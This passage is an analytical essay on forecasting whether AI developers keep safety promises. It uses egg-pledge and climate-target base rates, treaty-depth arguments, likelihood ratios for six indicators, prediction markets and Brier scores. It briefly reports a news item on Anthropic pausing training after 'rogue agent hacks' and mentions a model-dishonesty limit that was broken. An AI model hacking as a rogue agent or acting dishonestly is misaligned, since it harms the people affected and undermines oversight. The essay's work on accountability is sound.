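Food companies have a much better record of keeping their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups, tracks these pledges and publicly presses companies to keep them. Of the 1,147 companies in its 2025 report with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, 92% had fulfilled their pledges, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. Some did so late. The rate for pledges due by 2023 rose from 89% when the Alliance first reported it to 93% later, according to a comment on the forum post *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*.

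The Alliance counts companies, so a café chain has the same weight as a supermarket group. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out that this would overstate progress if the largest buyers fell short. Suppose 92 companies each buy a million eggs a year and keep their pledges, while eight each buy 50 million and don't. Then 92% of the companies have kept their pledges, but only 19% of the eggs are cage-free.

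Campaigners also accept some flexible readings of a pledge. Lagardère Travel Retail reported that its eggs were 100% cage-free worldwide, but 38% of the total in Asia was credits, which support cage-free production elsewhere. The Open Wing Alliance still praised the company for meeting its commitment. A stricter grader might mark the pledge as "reinterpreted", although the company disclosed the figure.

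State law is another partial explanation for the high rate. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs in recent years, and Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws may account for some of the corporate commitments. A company that must buy cage-free eggs for its Californian shops gives up less by keeping a national pledge.

Both the egg pledges and the climate targets had a measurable goal and a deadline, so specificity can't explain why companies kept so many more of the egg pledges. A more plausible reason is that campaigners followed up with egg buyers for years after a deadline, whereas hardly anybody noticed when a company missed its climate target. Switching egg suppliers is also easier than changing how a company uses energy. The available data don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

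### Whether high compliance means easy promises

A high rate of kept promises may show only that the promises required little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about international treaties. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had observed that countries usually comply with treaties even though enforcement is rare. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that better communication and technical help are more useful.

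Downs and colleagues accept the observation but reject the conclusion, because countries choose which treaties to sign. In their analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals, make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that has kept its music budget. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. A treaty's equivalent of musical difficulty is its *depth*, or how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done anyway.

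Compliance rates can be misleading. Suppose each company in an industry emits 100 units of pollution and would cut this to 92 without making any promise. Companies that break their promises also end up at 92.

| | Easy promise | Demanding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promised emissions | 90 | 60 |
| Depth (cut beyond 92) | 2 | 32 |
| Companies that keep the promise | 95% | 50% |
| Average cut that the promise caused | 1.9 | 16 |

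The demanding promise has a much worse compliance rate but reduces pollution more than eight times as much.

Promises that demand larger changes also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would charge each other tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5%. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened suspension must be longer. Even a threat to end the treaty permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

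The managerial school's main reply is that most breaches are not deliberate. Countries fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply or because circumstances change, and penalties do little about any of these. Retaliation can also do harm and endanger future cooperation. The managerial explanation fits some of the AI cases fairly well, such as the disagreement among Anthropic's staff about what a security standard covered. But Downs and colleagues answer that there is very little evidence that deep cooperation survives without better enforcement. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue for combining an approach based on consequences with one based on what people consider appropriate.

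Ambitious climate targets failed no more often than modest ones, but this is weak evidence against the argument about depth, because an ambitious target doesn't always require a company to change much. A company that was about to close its coal plants could set an ambitious target and meet it without changing its plans. The egg pledges are probably a better counterexample. The share of American hens in cage-free housing rose from 10% to 48% in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), so the industry changed a great deal while most companies kept their pledges, although state laws contributed to that change.

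The argument about depth applies directly to AI developers' records. For example, many companies received full scores on the White House commitment to mark AI-generated content because they had no such content. A grader should therefore write down, before a promise comes due, what the developer would probably do without it. If the developer would probably do the same thing anyway, keeping the promise is little evidence of whether it would keep a harder one.

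### Evidence for the six indicators

The table sets out what the research implies for each indicator.

| Indicator | Evidence from other industries | Does it predict compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Past track record | Short and Toffel found less follow-through among facilities with poor histories | Yes |
| Specificity of triggers | Companies kept 92% of egg pledges but 61% of climate targets, and both were specific | Not by itself |
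| Cost of compliance relative to revenue | High-emission industries achieved fewer climate targets; no study here measured cost against revenue | Probably |
| Independence of governance | None of these studies tested it | Unknown |
| External verification | Close monitoring by regulators or customers went with better compliance; compulsory certification of management systems had no measurable effect | Yes, if the outsiders check conduct and can respond to a breach |
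| Legal entrenchment | More climate targets vanished in countries with disclosure laws; state cage bans may have helped egg pledges | It depends on what the law requires |

The evidence on verification adds the most to the AI record, which contains almost no published compliance audits. It suggests that a grader should ask what an auditor inspects and who acts on a bad result. Anthropic's promised review of "procedural compliance" resembles the Responsible Care certificates, so it deserves only modest weight. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) similarly concludes that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

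The climate data are a good reason to add early progress on a promise to the six indicators. An outsider can observe this progress before the deadline, and unlike a track record, it concerns the promise being graded rather than earlier ones. A grader could use it for dated goals such as those on Anthropic's roadmap.

### How far the evidence transfers to AI

AI has far fewer companies than any of these samples, which could make compliance better or worse. A few companies are easier to watch than a thousand, and journalists cover AI developers much more closely than they covered the 88 companies that missed their climate targets. The American nuclear industry is an encouraging example, because King and Lenox cite research that credits its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But regulation had limited competition among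 nuclear operators, and the institute had the support of a government regulator. The institute twice sent the regulator its assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable powers over them.

AI developers also revise their promises much faster than companies revised their climate targets. Those targets lasted for years and companies reported progress annually, so it was often clear well before the deadline which ones were falling behind. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026. If a grader relies on a slow-moving indicator, the promise may change before the indicator does. But developers release several models a year, so a promise to test each model can be checked sooner than a ten-year emissions target.

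Success rates from other industries are probably too optimistic for the most important AI promises, because developers have more to lose by keeping them. An egg buyer that keeps its pledge pays somewhat more for one ingredient, while a developer that pauses may lose its place among the leading companies. But breaking these promises would also do more harm, so employees, regulators and the public could react more strongly than they did to missed climate targets. These studies don't show which effect would be larger.

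Some AI triggers may be reached only once, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. In the tariff model, a country keeps its promise because it wants the other country's cooperation in later periods. A company that buys eggs every week can likewise lose customers next month for what it does today. A developer deciding whether to pause at a very dangerous level of capability may expect later reactions from rivals and customers to matter much less, particularly if going ahead would give it a lasting lead. A promise to pause also involves no partial progress, so a grader can't watch a developer fall behind schedule.

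The outside figures are therefore most useful for AI promises that recur and resemble ordinary business duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. For these, a base rate of about 70% is a reasonable starting point, close to the adjusted figure for climate targets and well below the campaigners' figure for eggs. A grader should raise it if outsiders will check the result and lower it if the developer can drop the promise unnoticed. None of these industries supplies a base rate for a promise to stop work at a threshold that no model has reached, and using 70% there would make the forecast seem more precise than it is.

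## The indicators compared on one set of cases

A grader who starts from a base rate needs to know how much each indicator should change the forecast. One way to estimate this is to score all six indicators on the same promises, then compare the promises developers kept with those they did not.

### Ten promises

The scores below describe each promise shortly before it came due, under these rules.

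| Indicator | Favourable if |
|---|---|
| Track record | The developer had kept the most similar earlier promise |
| Specificity | Outsiders could have agreed on when the promise applied and what it required |
| Cost | Keeping the promise had a limited cost that the developer could afford |
| Governance | Somebody independent of the executives could have stopped a breach |
| Verification | An outsider with access to non-public evidence was due to check the promise |
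| Law | A law, contract or charter required the developer to keep the promise |

In the next table, + means favourable, − unfavourable and ? unclear. A dagger (†) marks a score that a reasonable grader could change.

| Promise | Track record | Specificity | Cost | Governance | Verification | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promise to protect model weights | ? | − | + | ? | − | − | Undisclosed |
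| xAI's Seoul deadline | ? | + | + | − | − | − | Kept late† |
| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge | ? | ?† | +† | + | − | − | Broken† |
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | − | + | ? | − | − | − | Broken† |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | ? | −† | ? | + | − | +† | Reinterpreted† |
| Google's evaluations for Deep Think | − | − | + | − | − | +† | Undisclosed† |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | + | ? | + | + | ? | − | Kept† |
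| Anthropic's pause commitment | ? | − | − | + | ? | − | Revised away |
| Anthropic's red-teaming goal | + | + | + | + | − | − | Kept† |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | ? | − | + | + | − | + | Undisclosed |

Most of the outcomes are open to dispute. xAI had only a draft at its deadline, and it argued that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model. The four-year period for OpenAI's computing pledge has not ended. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise for ordinary customers but not on its contractor platforms. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company had named a test for its red-teaming goal in advance, a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from its bug bounties. Anthropic wrote that report itself, so it judged whether it had met its own goal.

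The indicator scores are also open to dispute. OpenAI's risk tiers get a minus for specificity because the company promised to use them only where practicable. OpenAI also sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for harmful manipulation, so a missing tier there would not be a lapse. GPT-5.3-Codex gets a minus because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the wording, but the two commentators who found it clear would have given it a plus.

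Hindsight has probably influenced these scores, and the rule for cost is the most suspect. The idea that a limited cost matters came partly from three of the promises in the table, so those promises can't be used to test it independently. A scale developed by someone else would help. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers one, but it scores whole frameworks, so xAI's precise limit on dishonesty would get the same score as its vague promise about shutting down a system.

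### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of an indicator is the share of kept promises that have it, divided by the share of promises not kept that have it. A ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless for forecasting. To use the ratio, a grader converts the base rate to odds and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

To calculate the ratio, the grader must decide which outcomes count. Suppose the grader leaves out the three undisclosed promises, and also the pause commitment, because Anthropic followed its own revision procedure. Of the remaining six promises, developers kept three, including xAI's late framework, and did not keep the other three, including the one that OpenAI reinterpreted. Suppose also that an unclear score counts as not favourable.

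Two of the three promises that developers kept were specific, compared with one of the three they did not keep, so the ratio for specificity is (2/3) ÷ (1/3) = 2. All three kept promises had an affordable cost, compared with one of the three others, so the ratio for cost is 3.

A base rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. For a specific promise, the odds double to 14 to 3, a forecast of 14/17, or 82%. For a promise that isn't specific, the likelihood ratio is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5, so the odds halve to 7 to 6 and the forecast falls to 54%. The next table shows how much the favourable forecasts depend on the coding.

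| Coding | Ratio for specificity | Forecast | Ratio for cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 82% | 3 | 88% |
| The pause commitment counts as not kept | 2.7 | 86% | 4 | 90% |
| xAI's late framework counts as not kept | 1 | 70% | 2 | 82% |

Changing the score of one late document makes specificity worthless as a predictor. So does giving GPT-5.3-Codex a plus for specificity.

The increase in the second row is misleading. A grader who counts revised promises as failures should also use a lower base rate, because the share of promises kept in these cases falls from three in six to three in seven. Each base rate, combined with its own likelihood ratio, gives the same 67% forecast for a specific promise. The forecast stays the same because the pause commitment was not specific, so counting it as a failure doesn't affect how often developers kept specific promises.

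The sample is too small to give reliable ratios for the other four indicators. Governance has a ratio of 1. Track record has an infinite ratio, because no promise in the second group had a favourable score. Law has a ratio of zero, which would mean that a developer is certain to break any promise that the law requires it to keep. Verification has no ratio, because none of the ten promises had a clearly favourable score.

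Even the ratios that look sensible could easily be due to chance. If the indicators had nothing to do with the outcomes, specificity would still do at least this well half the time, and the cost indicator would do so one time in five. The six promises also come from only three companies, two from each. Anthropic kept both, OpenAI kept neither and xAI kept one, so any other difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would explain their results about as well as the indicators do.

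The cases are also not a fair sample of developers' promises, because each is in the table only because somebody wrote about it, usually to criticize the developer. Gallagher's essay about failures discusses five of the ten. The table therefore illustrates how the calculation works but is not evidence of whether the indicators work.

### Why the scores do not add up

The indicators overlap, so although it would be simpler to give a promise one point for each favourable indicator and add up the points, that would be a mistake even with good data. An independent board may be one reason why a developer has a good track record, in which case counting both counts the board's effect twice. Suppose two indicators each have a ratio of 2 but always appear together. Multiplying the ratios gives 4 and raises a 70% forecast to 90%, but the second indicator adds no information, so the forecast should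 rise only to 82%, as it would with one indicator. Adding points has the same flaw, because multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

The indicators also interact. A specific trigger should matter more when somebody checks whether a model has reached it. Suppose developers keep these shares of their promises:

| | Nobody checks | An auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | 60% | 65% |
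| Specific promise | 62% | 85% |

Specificity alone raises the share of promises kept by two percentage points, and an auditor alone raises it by five. If these effects simply added up, 67% of specific, audited promises would be kept, but the actual figure is 85%. Nearly all of AI developers' promises so far have been unaudited, and a grader who studied only those would conclude that specificity hardly matters.

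A third problem arises once developers know what graders look for. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes publishing grades partly because companies that want to look responsible might then improve their frameworks, in a "race to the top". The paper also warns of "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is, and published grades could encourage that too.

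Suppose an indicator is present for 60% of the promises that developers will keep and 30% of those they won't, a ratio of 2. Graders publish the indicator, and developers then add it to half of the promises that lack it, without otherwise changing their conduct. It is now present for 80% of the promises they will keep and 65% of those they won't. The ratio has fallen to about 1.2, so finding the indicator raises a 70% forecast that a promise will be kept only to 74%.

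Some indicators are easier to fake than others. A developer can attach a number to a threshold that its models will not reach for years, or hire an auditor to confirm that meetings took place. A record of delaying releases for safety reasons is harder to fake. But a developer can improve even its track record with little effort, by promising to do things it already planned to do. Graders should therefore recalculate the ratios from time to time using only promises made after they published the indicators.

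The rubric's possible formula for an overall grade multiplies a framework's scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance rather than adding them. The result measures overall quality, so it can rank frameworks differently from a forecast of adherence. Suppose one framework scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.4 for adherence and 0.5 for assurance, while another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first gets the higher grade (0.18 against 0.16), although its developer is much less likely to do what it promised. The grade also isn't a probability, so no later event could show that it was wrong.

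### Forecasts that people made in advance

People have also predicted developers' conduct without scoring indicators. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned, in Gallagher's summary, that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months after their prediction.

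This was a good prediction, made before the outcome was known. It is still hard to grade because it gave no probability or date and did not define "inconvenient". Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were inconvenient too, and the company kept most of them. Applied to every promise in the table, the prediction would have been right about the pause commitment and wrong about ASL-3.

The two analysts who assessed Anthropic's revision for GovAI wrote that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They mentioned this only after the company had dropped the commitment, so nobody can check how confident they were beforehand.

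A prediction market provides a better record. According to Mowshowitz, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the policy, responded by opening a market on Manifold, where people bet play money. Traders in the market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments…*, bet on whether the commitments in force in October 2023 would lead the company to stop building more powerful models for at least a month. They put the chance at 21% in an early 2025 copy of the market, 11% that October, and close to zero by April 2026.

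The traders were right to doubt that the commitments would cause a pause, but their price was not the probability that Anthropic would keep them. The market would resolve to "no" whether Anthropic avoided a pause by finishing its safeguards in time, as it largely did for ASL-3, or by rewriting the policy, as it did in 2026. A commenter also worried that a brief pause with token improvements would count as "yes", and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

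Other forecasts covered the whole industry. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 81 people together gave a 4% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause before 2026 (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce…*). A pause of any length would have counted, as long as the company halted every training run above a certain size for safety reasons. None of the three announced one in that time.

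Forecasters would have found 2026 harder. A related market listed on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* had given a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause research on AI capabilities before 2027. OpenAI's two-week halt to some training in August arguably qualifies. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, at a time when it no longer had a pause commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Forecasting whether a company will pause is therefore a separate task from forecasting whether it will keep its commitments, because a company can pause without having promised to and can abandon a promise to pause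 before it applies.

Anthropic's delays also make one critic's prediction difficult to score. In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the company if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Anthropic has since announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Mowshowitz set no minimum length or cost, so whether this delay qualifies is a matter of opinion.

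Some forecasts concern only the events that trigger a commitment. Six people on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would report a "high" risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved "yes" in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Such forecasts help a grader judge when a promise will come due, but the grader still needs a separate forecast of what the developer will do then.

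### A proper test

Testing the indicators requires numerical forecasts and a way to grade them. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability that the developer keeps its promise, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 82% scores 0.03 if the developer keeps the promise and 0.67 if it doesn't. Forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

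Anthropic has nearly run a small test of this kind on itself. When it set its first roadmap goals in February 2026, it said how confident it was of achieving most of them. The archive of previous goals includes the stated confidence and what the company later reported.

| Goal or part of a goal | Stated confidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | High | Done three days early |
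| Choose and begin experimental security projects | High | Done by the day after the target date |
| Assess models' alignment by methods other than interpretability | High | Tested its arguments less extensively than intended |
| Use interpretability in those assessments | Moderate | Done |
| Build a red-teaming method that matches the bug bounties | Moderate | Done early |
| Regularly check training data against Claude's principles | Moderate | Started, then stopped |

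Anthropic achieved two of the three goals in which it had high confidence and two of the three in which it had moderate confidence. If "high" means 90% and "moderate" means 65%, its Brier score is 0.25, which is what it would have scored by saying 50% every time. This score is harsh because it treats partial successes as failures, and six results are very few. But it shows that a single confident miss can cancel out several good forecasts. It also shows why forecasters need to give numbers, since Anthropic could reasonably say that it meant something else by "high".

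A fuller test of the indicators would have five steps:

1. An independent group copies every promise from the developers' frameworks on a set date. For each one it records the deadline or trigger and what will count as keeping the promise. It also decides in advance how to treat revisions. Habryka's market did this: if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that were not clearly stronger, the answer would be "no".
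2. Two people separately score the six indicators, using only documents from before that date and with the developers' names removed.
3. Forecasters estimate the chance that the developer will keep each promise if it comes due. They separately estimate the chance that outsiders will be able to tell.
4. Other people, who have not seen the indicator scores or the forecasts, decide the outcomes. They set aside any promise whose trigger no model has reached.
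5. The group compares the Brier scores of forecasts based on the indicators with those of forecasts based only on the base rate, and with those of people who used their own judgement.

Removing names would only partly hide which developer is being scored, because anyone who follows the field will recognise a phrase such as "Responsible Scaling Officer". Separating the people who score the indicators from those who decide the outcomes is more important, because it prevents a known failure from lowering a developer's score for governance or clarity.

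The test would need many promises. If specificity has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the base rate is 70%, a forecaster who uses only the base rate can expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who also uses specificity can expect 0.19. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability would take roughly 320 independent promises. A dozen developers that each release several models a year could produce that many within a few years if every promised test and report counted. But promises from the same company are not independent, so the test would need more than 320. Most of them would also be routine, so the result might not apply to a promise to stop work.

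Forecasters could begin with promises that come due soon. The October version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists five open goals, four of them due between 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027. For one goal due in January, Anthropic says it will publish either a proposal on policies for the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Almost any developer could keep that promise, so a forecaster would learn little from it. The goal of building, by 1 January, a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement is a better test because the company could fail to meet it.
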